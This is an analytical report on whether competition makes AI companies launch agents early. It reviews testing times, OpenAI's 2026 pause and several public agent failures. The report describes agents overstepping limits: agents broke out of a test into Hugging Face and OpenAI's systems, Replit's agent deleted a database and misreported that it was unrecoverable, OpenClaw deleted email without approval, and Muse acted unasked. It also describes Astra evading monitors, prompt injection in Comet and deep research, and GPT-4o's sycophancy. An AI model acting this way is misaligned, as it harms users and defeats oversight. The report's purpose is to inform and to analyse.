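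Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. These promises apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
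| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor is close behind, and its safeguards are weak or unknown | No commitment to delay |

The last row is not in the policy, but it follows from what the policy omits. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts the least safety in this situation. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too, and in April 2026 it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

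This is good evidence that competition changed a written promise. Anthropic said so itself and was criticized for it. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reported that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments. The evidence about how competition affects releases is much weaker. Anthropic states that it has not yet faced the situation it fears, in which it would have to pause while less careful companies carried on. Both companies' policies also concern catastrophes, and neither determines how long a company tests an email agent for errors such as deleting invoices.

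Competition can also raise standards. Anthropic says that after it introduced its first policy of this kind in 2023, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. It also says that some companies have since built filters like Anthropic's to guard against biological weapons.

### Reports of shortened testing

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days, as summarised by Chivers (2025) in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reported that testers had six months for GPT-4 in 2023, while some now had less than a week. The word "reckless" came from a current tester, who thought the company should be getting more cautious. City AM linked the change to OpenAI's race with Google, Meta and xAI.

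According to The Decoder, Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness, and OpenAI pointed to the efficiency of automated tests. When Obsolete, a publication on AI, asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson referred it to the updated Preparedness Framework. Neither reply, as reported, included a different figure for the testing time.

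The claim is therefore probably right for some models, but its importance depends on how much automation helped. In the testing model above, a company that tests for one week instead of 26 must remove danger 26 times as fast to have the same amount left at launch. Automated tests might manage that for failures people have already thought of, but human testers were the ones who sensed that something was off with the flattering GPT-4o update. Six months is a demanding baseline, though, because much of what OpenAI learned from testing GPT-4 would have helped it test later models.

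Two complaints about how OpenAI tests its models may matter more than the number of days allowed for testing. A former technical employee objected that the company tests "checkpoints", versions of a model that it keeps developing before release. OpenAI answered that these are nearly identical to the final models. The sycophancy case suggests that a late change can matter, although in that case the company did test the version it launched. The second complaint is about fine-tuning, in which testers give a model extra training to see how much dangerous help a determined person could get from it. The Decoder noted that OpenAI's safety report for its o3-mini model gave a result of this kind only for the older GPT-4o. Outsiders can check this in the report itself, without relying on an anonymous source.

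More recent testing periods seem to have been longer. OpenAI says it spent several weeks testing GPT-5.6 Sol, for example. But that figure covers the company's own work, while the 2025 complaints came partly from outside testers about the time they were given, so the two aren't directly comparable.

In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied it. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that separate senior staff now handle biological and cyber risk, and that they all report to OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, according to a company spokesperson. The Financial Times and OpenAI disagree about whether to call that a disbanding. The Next Web, which published Constantin's article, conceded that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before publishing. The reorganisation might make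 it easier for a risk to end up with no one responsible for it, but it does not show that anyone tested less.

### Quality at companies that ship fast

Ordinary bugs can show signs of haste that a safety report would not mention. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) collects examples from companies whose engineers write much of their code with AI. One is from Anthropic, where Claude was writing more than 80% of production code at the time. On Claude's home page, whatever a customer typed in the first second or so disappeared when the rest of the page loaded. This happened to every paying customer on every visit, yet apparently nobody at Anthropic had noticed. The bug was gone three days after Orosz complained publicly.

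An Amazon briefing note seen by the Financial Times described a "trend of incidents" in the online shop and listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. Amazon began requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior colleague's approval for changes made with AI. Earlier, in December 2025, a cost calculator for Amazon's cloud customers went down for 13 hours after engineers let the company's Kiro coding agent make changes and the agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment. Orosz blames the engineers for giving the agent too much freedom, but also points out that companies like Amazon strongly encourage staff to use such agents for as much work as possible.

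Some of this pressure comes from inside the companies. An engineering manager at Meta told Orosz that managers there now consider each engineer's AI use when assessing performance. Uber found that engineers who use AI heavily submit 52% more code changes than the others, but Orosz noticed that the company's figures did not cover quality. An engineer assessed on AI use has a reason to submit more code whether or not a rival is about to launch anything.

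These are anecdotes, and Orosz does not compare them with how often the same companies' software failed before AI wrote it. But they fit the prediction by Arora and colleagues that cheap repairs encourage early release. Anthropic built Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, in ten days, and Microsoft needed two to three months to launch its response. Orosz concludes that moving fast with "okay quality" makes good business sense for Anthropic, because it can fix the flaws and still be months ahead. That seems right for a bug that makes text vanish from a box, but not for an agent that can delete files.

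### OpenAI slows down

OpenAI slowed down in the summer of 2026, so competition does not simply force companies to go faster. In July, its agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and code. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which it ran training, then restored it with new restrictions. On 7 August it announced, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had reached its Critical level for cyberattacks. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this might be the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically over cyber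 concerns.

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026. OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for good results, and gives an agent much of its skill. The company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Before the break-in, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. It now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on any model as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, and for all use of Astra with tools. Staff are expected to pause the activity if the monitor flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary and they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

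OpenAI estimated that this monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models it watched. Its share of the company's total computing depends on how much the monitor covered, which OpenAI did not say. If it covered half of everything OpenAI ran, for example, the overall figure would be 10%. A spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

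The pause hurt OpenAI, but probably less than it sounds. Fortune (2026) reported that work on customer-facing products continued. Experts told Fortune that the computing for OpenAI's investigation of the break-in probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, a small sum for a company that has committed hundreds of billions to infrastructure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the week after the restrictions of 7 August, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work it covers. The number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the processors, and that the total fell by only about 2%.

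OpenAI had therefore slowed one model that week, but by this measure its research as a whole hardly slowed. Researchers may have used the processors for less valuable work, so the loss could be larger than 2%. But a company that can move its researchers to other models loses much less by pausing one of them, so caution is easier than an analysis that assumes a single product would suggest.

The delay to Astra's release was also short. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed that the model was at the Critical level and disclosed that the company had restarted the large training run on 28 August, ten days after announcing the hold. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Its posts don't give the original planned date, so outsiders can't tell how many of those days were delay.

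OpenAI used the time to build a test based on the break-in, in which an agent with a very hard task has an opportunity to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, with its usual safeguards off, tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI also released Astra with an unsolved problem. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than Sol to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI judged this acceptable because Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall. The tests and published results show that the company cared about more than speed, though if it had cared only about caution, it might have waited until it understood why the monitors had become less reliable.

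### Caution, public pressure or law

OpenAI gave safety as its reason, and Sam Altman said that "getting AI safety right is more important than any company's momentum". He added that the company still expected to ship new models soon. The order of events partly supports him. OpenAI imposed the first restrictions because it had discovered that agents had compromised its own infrastructure, and almost any company would have done the same, whatever its view of AI risk. The long hold on the largest training run is better evidence of caution, because OpenAI kept it in place after the two-week pause while it learned more about how its models behaved.

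TechSpot wondered how much Senator Bernie Sanders had influenced OpenAI's slowdown. He had written to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, threatening Senate action if they did not act, and made the threat public on 10 August. OpenAI announced the slowdown eight days later. But it had restricted training on 20 July and paused some of its work on Astra by 7 August, so the letter cannot have caused either step. It could have affected how long the later restrictions lasted, or how prominently OpenAI described them. The break-in was also embarrassing, and OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it reason both to look careful and to keep launching products.

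No law appears to have ordered the pause. OpenAI's own framework called for something like it, since a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development as well as before release. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On 18 August, with evidence that Astra might already be there, the company was still promising the update. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, and said it was still working on a framework for this. A voluntary policy can affect what a company does, but the same company writes it, interprets it and decides when to revise it.

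Anthropic faced much of the same competition but reached a different conclusion. Days before OpenAI's announcement, it published a 186-page risk report and argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. Either company could be right about its own models, but the difference suggests that companies have some room for judgement despite competition, and that the recent break-in probably influenced OpenAI's decision more than any change in the market did. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety group, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but said market pressure would partly determine how long it lasted.

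The delays of June 2026 are easier to explain, because the US government caused them. An executive order that month called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. It also reports that OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

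The second case shows that release dates can mislead readers about a company's caution. From outside, the limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol looked like the iterative deployment that OpenAI has long recommended, so anyone treating gradual releases as signs of company caution would have included it. The government's reasons are also hard to check. In November 2026, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing arrangement.

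All of this fits a weaker claim about competition than the one in the race models. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested early in 2026 that no single company could slow down without regulation. Then, after a serious failure, OpenAI slowed some of its work for a few weeks. No company has yet shown that it would hold back its main product for many months while a rival took its customers. In a joint letter, the leading labs asked governments to help build ways to slow automated AI development, which suggests that they doubt any company would.

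### Surveys of companies that run agents

Most companies that launch agents are banks, shops and airlines that build them for their customers on another company's model. In 2026, Sinch, a Swedish company that sells messaging and voice services to businesses, surveyed 2,527 decision-makers in ten countries. It found that 74% had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after deploying it (Digital Journal, *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents*, 2026). The figure was 81% among companies with the most mature AI governance.

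Sinch sells some of the services companies need to run agents that talk to customers, so a finding that agents often fail in use helps it sell better infrastructure. That doesn't make the figure wrong, but it is a reason to ask what respondents counted as a rollback. The term could mean abandoning a year-long project or restoring last week's version for an afternoon. The email company in the first section, which removed its agent's delete function for a month, could truthfully have answered yes or no when asked whether it had rolled back an agent.

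There are at least four possible explanations for the 81% other than that governance does not work. One is that companies with good monitoring may notice failures that others miss. A company that never checks its logs, for example, will not know that an agent is deleting invoices, so it will not withdraw the agent for that reason. Another is that mature governance usually includes a quick way to switch an agent off, which makes people more likely to do so.

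Or the better-governed companies may run more agents. If each agent independently has a 25% chance of later being withdrawn, a company with five agents has a 76% chance of at least one withdrawal, and a company with six has an 82% chance. One extra agent would account for the whole difference. The causation could also go the other way, if companies tightened their governance because an agent had embarrassed them.

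Better survey questions could distinguish between these explanations. If monitoring is responsible, the well-governed companies should find failures sooner and lose less from each one. If they just run more agents, the gap should disappear if Sinch counts withdrawals per agent. If they learned from a bad experience, their first withdrawal should come before the new rules. The 81% only measures how many companies have ever withdrawn an agent, so it is not good evidence for or against governance.

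Academic researchers have asked different questions. Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, surveyed 306 people who build agents and studied 20 projects in depth, across 26 fields. Most teams kept their agents on a short lead: 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. Reliability was the biggest difficulty, and 74% of the teams relied mainly on people to judge whether the agent had done well. (The match with Sinch's 74% is a coincidence.)

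The teams wanted to launch, but many of them dealt with unreliable agents by giving them less to do on their own, so these results do not look much like a reckless race. The reliance on human judgement is more worrying, because someone who can check 100 results a day would need 100 working days to check the 10,000 tests in the earlier example. Teams under pressure to launch will probably check far fewer.

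The two surveys also reached different people. Pan and colleagues studied agents in production, so projects that companies had withdrawn were less likely to appear, while Sinch asked managers about such withdrawals. Most working agents could therefore be simple and closely supervised even if most large companies have withdrawn at least one.

The limit of ten steps is probably out of date. By mid-August 2026, agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 working days of effort for every day worked by the company's research staff. People at OpenAI still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. A research lab full of AI experts is better placed to intervene than a bank's customer service department, and OpenAI is unusual in publishing this figure.

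Self-reports like these can show that withdrawing an agent is normal and that builders consider reliability their main problem. They can't give a failure rate, because respondents only report the failures they notice. They are also weak evidence about motives, because a manager who launched early because a rival had may remember being confident, especially if the agent worked. Statements that embarrass the company making them deserve more weight, such as Anthropic's admission that competition influenced its policy, or OpenAI's disclosure that most of the computing power it took from Astra went to other models. Records that a regulator or court could demand, such as planned launch dates, lists of required tests and the exceptions managers approved, would be better still, because companies write them before anyone knows how the launch will go.

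## Case histories of agents released to the public

Failures that become public leave a record of dated complaints, the company's reply, and sometimes a retest by an outsider. This record usually shows more about the repair than about the decision to launch. The cases below cover five agents and, for contrast, a version of GPT-4o that only produced text.

### Meta's Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal agent, for adults in the United States on 8 September 2026. The agent can send email, book travel, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, according to *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026). It runs on a virtual machine, a simulated computer on Meta's servers that holds both the agent and the user's data. In *Introducing Muse* (2026), Meta said it had built the agent "from the ground up" to be safe and private, and that each user would decide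 how much access it got.

Muse reached the top of the US iPhone download chart within about two weeks, according to *Meta's Muse AI Agents Sometimes Tagged in Human Contractors* (Pearl, 2026). By then Meta was expanding a test in which Muse made phone calls for users and human contractors handled some of the calls. Instinct, a rival agent from a start-up, added phone calls at about the same time.

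OpenAI launched dots on 29 September, three weeks after Muse. Fried (2026), in *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*, called the product "an answer to Meta's Muse". A source told Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI unveils 'dots' to rival to Meta's Muse*, that OpenAI staff had worked long hours in the weeks before the launch, and that the company had held back most other major launches for two weeks so that it could present everything at its developer conference. The launch looks rushed, but the conference date could explain that even without competition from Meta.

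Dots also had a narrower launch than Muse. OpenAI offered them only to customers on its more expensive plans and left out the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. A dot has to ask before it permanently deletes data, changes a password or installs software. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) noted that dots ran on the existing GPT-6 Astra because OpenAI had delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns less than a day earlier.

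The first complaints appeared less than three weeks after Muse's release. On 28 September, *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) reported that Muse had handled a man's Facebook Marketplace listing, agreed a price, given the buyer the seller's address and arranged a pickup without the seller realising that anyone was coming. Meta said it was investigating, and it was unclear whether he had authorised this earlier without understanding what he was agreeing to. On the same day, AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) relayed a claim that Muse had copied a user's private messages from a Mac to Meta's servers after being told not to.

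The largest set of complaints came from Meta's own staff. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters investigation published on 18 November, drew on more than two dozen internal posts written since the launch. Employees described messages about childcare they hadn't requested and orders they hadn't placed. One was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it added the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it, and wrote that he was afraid it was "sending other's bank info to me". Another employee said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission (Constantin, 2026, *An extreme privacy violation*).

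Muse may have mixed up accounts and shown customers other people's bank balances, or it may have made the balances up. These explanations differ greatly in seriousness. In early November, a member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues he thought Muse was inventing things to tell users, often about money or security, when its built-in prompts made it contact them between sessions. A Meta spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, told Reuters that many of the suspected mix-ups were hallucinations and that the company had already dealt with them.

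Reuters could not establish which explanation was right. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, calls the stray messages confirmed hallucinations but doesn't say who confirmed them. The exact figures prove little, since a language model can invent $2,722.58 as easily as a round number. Meta could compare the balances with data that other users' agents had handled, but neither account mentions such a check. Meta's hallucination explanation is plausible because it is based on a specific feature that would produce messages like these, but Meta also has the most to lose if the other explanation is right.

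Muse reminded one employee to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she did not recall giving it access. Reuters, working with Signal staff and the AI Now Institute, then asked Muse to read Signal messages on several devices. It succeeded on an Android phone and an Apple laptop but failed on an iPhone. Where it succeeded, it used broad permissions from its initial setup rather than the tool for connecting individual apps. Bot Mutiny's *Reuters Tests Show Muse Accessing Signal Text Through Device Permissions* (2026) points out that this doesn't mean Muse broke Signal's encryption. Messages have to be readable on the recipient's device, and Muse had access to the device.

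One Meta employee reported that Muse had permission to read Android notifications by default. A Meta spokesperson answered that Android users must opt in and that Mac users must confirm their choice in a separate settings screen. Both accounts could be accurate if many users accepted a permission request during setup without realising that it covered the text of their private messages.

The problems were fixed unevenly. Meta may have fixed the hallucinations by 18 November, at most a few weeks after the team's explanation, but it didn't date or describe the change in its reply. Access to Signal still worked when Reuters tested it. Apple restricted this access on Macs in the week of the Reuters report, about seven weeks after the first complaint about Mac messages, by changing its operating system to give users more control over what agents can reach. Other companies protected themselves by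 restricting agents. JPMorgan Chase won't let them act in customers' accounts, and Amazon won't let Muse shop on its site. Ma adds that the network upgrades needed for such barriers may be contributing to a recent surge in outages, which may affect people who have never used an agent.

Nobody has published a count of the people affected. Muse had more than 10 million downloads by November, and Meta says that about a quarter of those who set up accounts return each day. If every download led to an account, 2.5 million people would use Muse each day, and a failure that affected one in 100,000 of them would affect 25 people a day. Roberts called the cases Reuters had found "isolated incidents", which at this scale could describe even a failure that happens every day.

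Meta said that employee testing gives it feedback for building privacy safeguards. It also said that staff and the public use different versions of Muse, so some of these failures may never have reached customers. But the staff posts date from after the launch, so employees were finding basic privacy problems while millions of other people were using the product.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued against industry-wide safety standards, saying that companies already have reasons to build safe products, including customers' trust and legal risk. Muse's terms of service weaken the legal reason by holding users responsible for what the agent does. In the testing model above, moving part of the damage to customers lowers D, which gives the company a reason to launch earlier.

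### Replit's coding agent

Replit sells an agent that builds and runs software for people who may not know how to program. In July 2025 the company was competing with Cursor, Lovable and several others, and its annualized sales had grown about tenfold since the end of 2024, to roughly $100 million. Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software founders, was building an application with the agent and posting daily about his progress.

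On 18 July Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted his application's live production database, which contained records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies. He had declared a code freeze, an instruction to change nothing without his approval. The failure involved no adversary, and he discovered it quickly because he was working with the agent at the time.

The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature could not restore the database. He tried it anyway and it worked. A less persistent customer might have believed the agent and started over. People investigating an agent's failure often begin by asking the agent what happened, and in this case the agent was wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

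Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, called the deletion unacceptable and said it should never have been possible. He contacted Lemkin on the day of the post, and over the following weekend Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones, so that an agent working on an unfinished version of an application would have no access to live data. Masad also promised a mode in which customers could plan with the agent without letting it change anything, a refund for Lemkin, and a review of what had gone wrong.

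Separating the databases was a permission fix, the second of the five kinds described earlier. The code freeze had been only an instruction in a conversation. Lemkin complained that Replit had no way to enforce one, and that the agent broke the freeze again shortly after he wrote about it. Separate databases work whether or not the model follows its instructions. A customer can still undo the protection by giving the agent the password to the live database, but for customers who don't, this is probably the most durable fix in any of these cases.

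Software teams had kept development and production apart for decades, so Replit could have identified the risk without a million users. OpenAI's argument that some failures appear only in real use is much weaker here than it would be for the accountant's 48 invoices. Replit may have left out the separation because of pressure to launch, or because it was selling simplicity to beginners and one database is simpler than two.

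The publicity about Replit's failure did not prevent similar failures elsewhere. Five months later, Amazon's Kiro agent deleted and rebuilt a live environment. Amazon's engineers had also given their agent more authority than the task needed. Replit had repaired its own product, but other companies still had to read about the failure, recognise the same weakness in their own setups, and spend time fixing it before anything had gone wrong.

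### Comet and ChatGPT's research agent

Outside researchers privately reported prompt injection vulnerabilities in the next two agents. Each agent's maker shipped a fix that turned out to be incomplete.

Perplexity, an AI search company, launched its Comet browser on 9 July 2025, at first mainly for subscribers paying $200 a month. Its agent can read pages and act on websites where the user is logged in. The Browser Company was already testing a rival AI browser, Google was adding its Gemini model to Chrome, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Atlas in October. Brave, which makes a competing browser and was developing its own agent, examined Comet and found that an attacker could use text on a web page to take over the agent and expose data from the user's other accounts.

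Brave later published the dates:

- **25 July:** Brave reported the vulnerability to Perplexity, 16 days after launch.
- **27 July:** Perplexity acknowledged it and released a first fix.
- **28 July:** Brave retested Comet, found the fix incomplete, and sent Perplexity more detail.
- **11 August:** Brave gave a week's notice that it would publish.
- **13 August:** Brave tested again, and the vulnerability appeared to be gone.
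- **20 August:** Brave published its account, then added an update that further testing had shown Perplexity still hadn't fully dealt with this kind of attack.

Perplexity appeared to have repaired a serious flaw in Comet within 48 hours, but the fix didn't fully hold. A second fix took until 13 August, 19 days after the report, and was also incomplete. Perplexity told reporters that the vulnerability was fixed and that it had worked directly with Brave to repair it. The two companies may have meant different things by "fixed". Perplexity could have blocked the particular attack that Brave sent it while related attacks still worked. This difference matters with prompt injection because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. In October, Brave published another weakness of the same kind in Comet.

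There is no public evidence that anyone used the flaw against a real customer. Brave had a commercial reason to embarrass Perplexity, but it published dates that Perplexity could have disputed, and it recorded that it had wrongly thought the second fix worked. Although it was a competitor, Brave reported the flaw privately after finding it and went back three times to check the repair. Few customers would have done any of this, so the case complicates the argument that competition makes agents more dangerous.

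Deep research, ChatGPT's research agent, went through the same sequence more slowly. OpenAI launched it in February 2025, two months after Google released a product of the same name. The agent spends many minutes searching for information and then writes a report. Users could later connect it to private sources such as their email. Radware, a security company, found that a single email could make the agent send private data from a user's inbox to an outsider, without the user clicking on anything.

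Radware reported this on 18 June 2025. OpenAI fixed it in early August and marked the report as resolved on 3 September, and Radware published its first account on 18 September. On 26 September, Radware told OpenAI it had found a way round the protection. OpenAI fixed that on 16 December, and Radware published its second account on 8 January 2026.

The first fix lasted about seven weeks before someone reported a way past it. For about 130 of the 181 days between the first report and the second fix, OpenAI had a report from Radware of a flaw it had not yet fixed. Radware knew of no attack on real users in the first case, but attacks could have gone unnoticed. The data left from OpenAI's servers, not the customer's computer, so a company's own security software would have had little chance of detecting it.

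Radware sells protection against attacks and got more publicity from its second discovery, so there is reason to be careful with its more alarming descriptions, though not with its dates, which OpenAI could check. OpenAI later wrote about its Atlas browser that prompt injection, like scams, was unlikely ever to be fully "solved". If that's right, such a fix is best judged by how much harder it makes the next attack, which researchers tried to measure in the experiments discussed later.

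Neither Perplexity nor OpenAI would have known from its own first check that its repair was incomplete. In both cases, the people who had found the original flaw chose to return to it. A vulnerability may get only the first fix if the person who reported it moves on to other work.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw began as a personal project of Peter Steinberger, an Austrian software developer, who published it in November 2025 as Clawdbot and renamed it twice in late January 2026. Users install it on their own computers, connect it to a language model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, and send it instructions through messaging apps. The agent can read files, run programs and manage email. The software is open source, so anyone can read, copy and change its code.

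OpenClaw had no marketing department or launch deadline, but it spread faster than people could secure it. Censys, a company that scans the internet, found that the number of publicly reachable copies rose from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in the last week of January. Anyone could try to connect to these copies, though this does not mean that anyone had broken into them. At about the same time, Koi Security examined 2,857 add-ons in OpenClaw's public store and judged 341 (12%) to be malicious. The project also released a fix for a serious vulnerability, later numbered CVE-2026-25253, that could have let an attacker take control of a user's agent.

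The most widely reported failure happened in February 2026 and involved no attacker. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, whose job is to make AI systems do what people intend, let OpenClaw work on her email. She had told it to suggest what to delete and wait for her approval, but it started deleting emails without it. She messaged it from her phone to stop, which had no effect, so she ran to the computer it was running on and stopped it there. Yicai, the Chinese business news site that later published *Meta Muse引爆个人Agent后，OpenAI发布dots正面迎战* (吕, 2026), reported in a headline of 24 February that more than 200 emails were lost.

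Yue had tried the agent on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. By her account, her much larger real inbox filled the agent's working memory, the software shortened the earlier conversation to make room, and her instruction to wait was lost. OpenAI later found the same weakness in its own models during long runs. The case also shows how a test smaller than the real task can mislead, since the test inbox never held enough mail to trigger the failure.

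She seems too hard on herself in calling it a rookie mistake. She was an expert in this exact problem, gave a clear instruction, and had tested the agent and watched it work, but it still failed. A stop button that worked from her phone would have helped more than further expertise. The harm was probably small, since she noticed within minutes and most email services keep deleted messages for a few weeks. An accountant who had left the same agent running overnight would not have found out until the next morning.

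Replit could separate its databases by changing its own service. Nobody has that kind of control over OpenClaw, because users run it themselves. Its maintainers can publish a corrected version, but each user has to install it, and a user who has modified the code may have to adapt the fix by hand. The people who run the add-on store can remove a malicious add-on from the store, but not from computers that already have it. Employers can ban the software on work machines, but often won't know about copies at home.

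The companies that supply the model can retrain it to be more careful, which affects every copy of OpenClaw that uses it, or refuse to serve a particular user. They can't add a confirmation step before deletion, because that belongs in the harness on the user's computer. A user who dislikes the change can connect a different model, including one with published weights running on the same computer.

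If 100,000 people have a flawed version and half of those who still have it update each week, 6,250 will still have it after four weeks, and attackers will know from the published fix where to look. In practice the result is probably worse, because the people who update in the first week are the careful ones. Someone who installed the agent, used it for an afternoon and forgot about it may never update.

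Openness had some benefits. Outsiders could inspect the code without permission, and they found many problems within weeks. A closed product might have had as many flaws and fewer people looking for them. The project also responded quickly, and in February it began scanning add-ons for malicious software. But these efforts protected only the users who kept up with the project's warnings and updates.

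OpenAI hired Steinberger in mid-February, and OpenClaw was to continue under an independent foundation. Muse and dots, which do much the same work as OpenClaw, appeared about seven months later, with the agent running on the company's servers. This makes repairs easier, but a single mistake by the maker can reach every customer at once.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 is a useful contrast because OpenAI controlled everything that needed changing. It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Over the weekend, users posted examples of absurd flattery. OpenAI made an emergency change to the system prompt on Sunday night and began rolling back the update on Monday 28 April. It published a short account on 29 April and a much longer one on 2 May.

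The longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, gives the reasoning behind the launch, which the other cases lack. OpenAI had to decide whether a few expert testers' unease outweighed good results everywhere else, and it went ahead with the launch. The company wrote that this "was the wrong call".

OpenAI also thought the likely cause was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. People tend to give good ratings to answers that agree with them. The company promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was testers' judgement rather than a measurement, and to announce even small updates. It hadn't announced this one properly because it expected the effect to be subtle.

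The April version never returned, but GPT-4o remained sycophantic after the rollback. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that GPT-4o had given sycophantic replies to 14.5% of prompts designed to provoke them, compared with less than 6% for the new model. A rollback also restores the previous version's faults, and in this case people had stopped complaining about them because the April version was so much worse. Many users also liked GPT-4o's manner. OpenAI withdrew the model when GPT-5 came out, but brought it back for paying customers within days after users protested.

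Nobody knows how much harm the model did in those four days. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, and OpenAI acknowledged that the behaviour could raise concerns about mental health and risky decisions. The model could not send money or delete files, so OpenAI had no payments or deletions to reverse. But if someone left a job or stopped taking medicine after four days of encouragement, the harm might be no easier to undo than the deletion of a database, and it would be much harder to find in the logs. The fast repair also depended on the product being a chatbot, because the flattery appeared in ordinary conversations, where thousands of users noticed it and posted screenshots. An agent's error may go unnoticed in a folder that nobody opens.

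### Cause and frequency

A well-documented case can prove that a failure is possible and show how it happened. The Replit case showed that telling an agent not to touch a database is not enough to protect it. Dates can also establish the order of events. Brave's account shows that Perplexity's first fix came before the retest that found it incomplete, so the second fix was not a routine improvement.

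These cases can't show how often agents fail. Employees wrote two dozen posts complaining about Muse, but Meta has not published how many employees tested it. If each post came from a different person, 1.2% of testers complained if there were 2,000 of them, and about 0.05% if there were 50,000. One employee may also have written several posts. The cases aren't a fair sample either. Lemkin and Yue worked in technology and had large audiences, so reporters heard about their losses. Brave and Radware look for vulnerabilities as part of their business. Losses that users blame on themselves, such as a shop owner's lost customer list, go unreported.

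Publicly reported failures are also mostly ones that a person could easily see and describe, such as a missing database or a user being shown a stranger's bank balance. If an agent chose the more expensive of two suppliers for six months, people would probably be less likely to notice or report it. The short detection lags in several of these cases may therefore not be representative of agents in general.

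The evidence that competition caused any of these failures is weaker still. All the companies had rivals, but so does almost every company that launches an agent, including those whose agents work. Stronger evidence would be a document in which somebody proposed more testing and somebody else refused because of a rival's launch date. Only the GPT-4o case has a published account of the argument before launch. That account mentions good test results and happy users but no rival, though a company might leave a rival out of its own account. OpenClaw fits the theory least well, since it had perhaps the weakest safeguards of all and began as one man's free project. Eager users can adopt an agent before it has been adequately tested even when no companies are competing to sell it.

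Competition fits the timing of Muse and dots better, and it may explain why OpenAI's staff worked late in September. But it doesn't explain why Meta offered its agent to every American adult while OpenAI started with a smaller group and made dots ask before deleting anything.

| Product and rivals | Who found the failure | Time to fix | Did the fix hold? | Known harm | What became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
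| Muse, September 2026; Instinct, then dots | Users, Meta staff, Reuters with Signal and AI Now | Hallucinations: weeks, by Meta's account. Mac access: about seven weeks, by Apple | Unclear; access to Signal still worked in Reuters' tests | An unapproved booking, a shared address, exposed messages; total unknown | Leaked staff posts and a brief reply from Meta |
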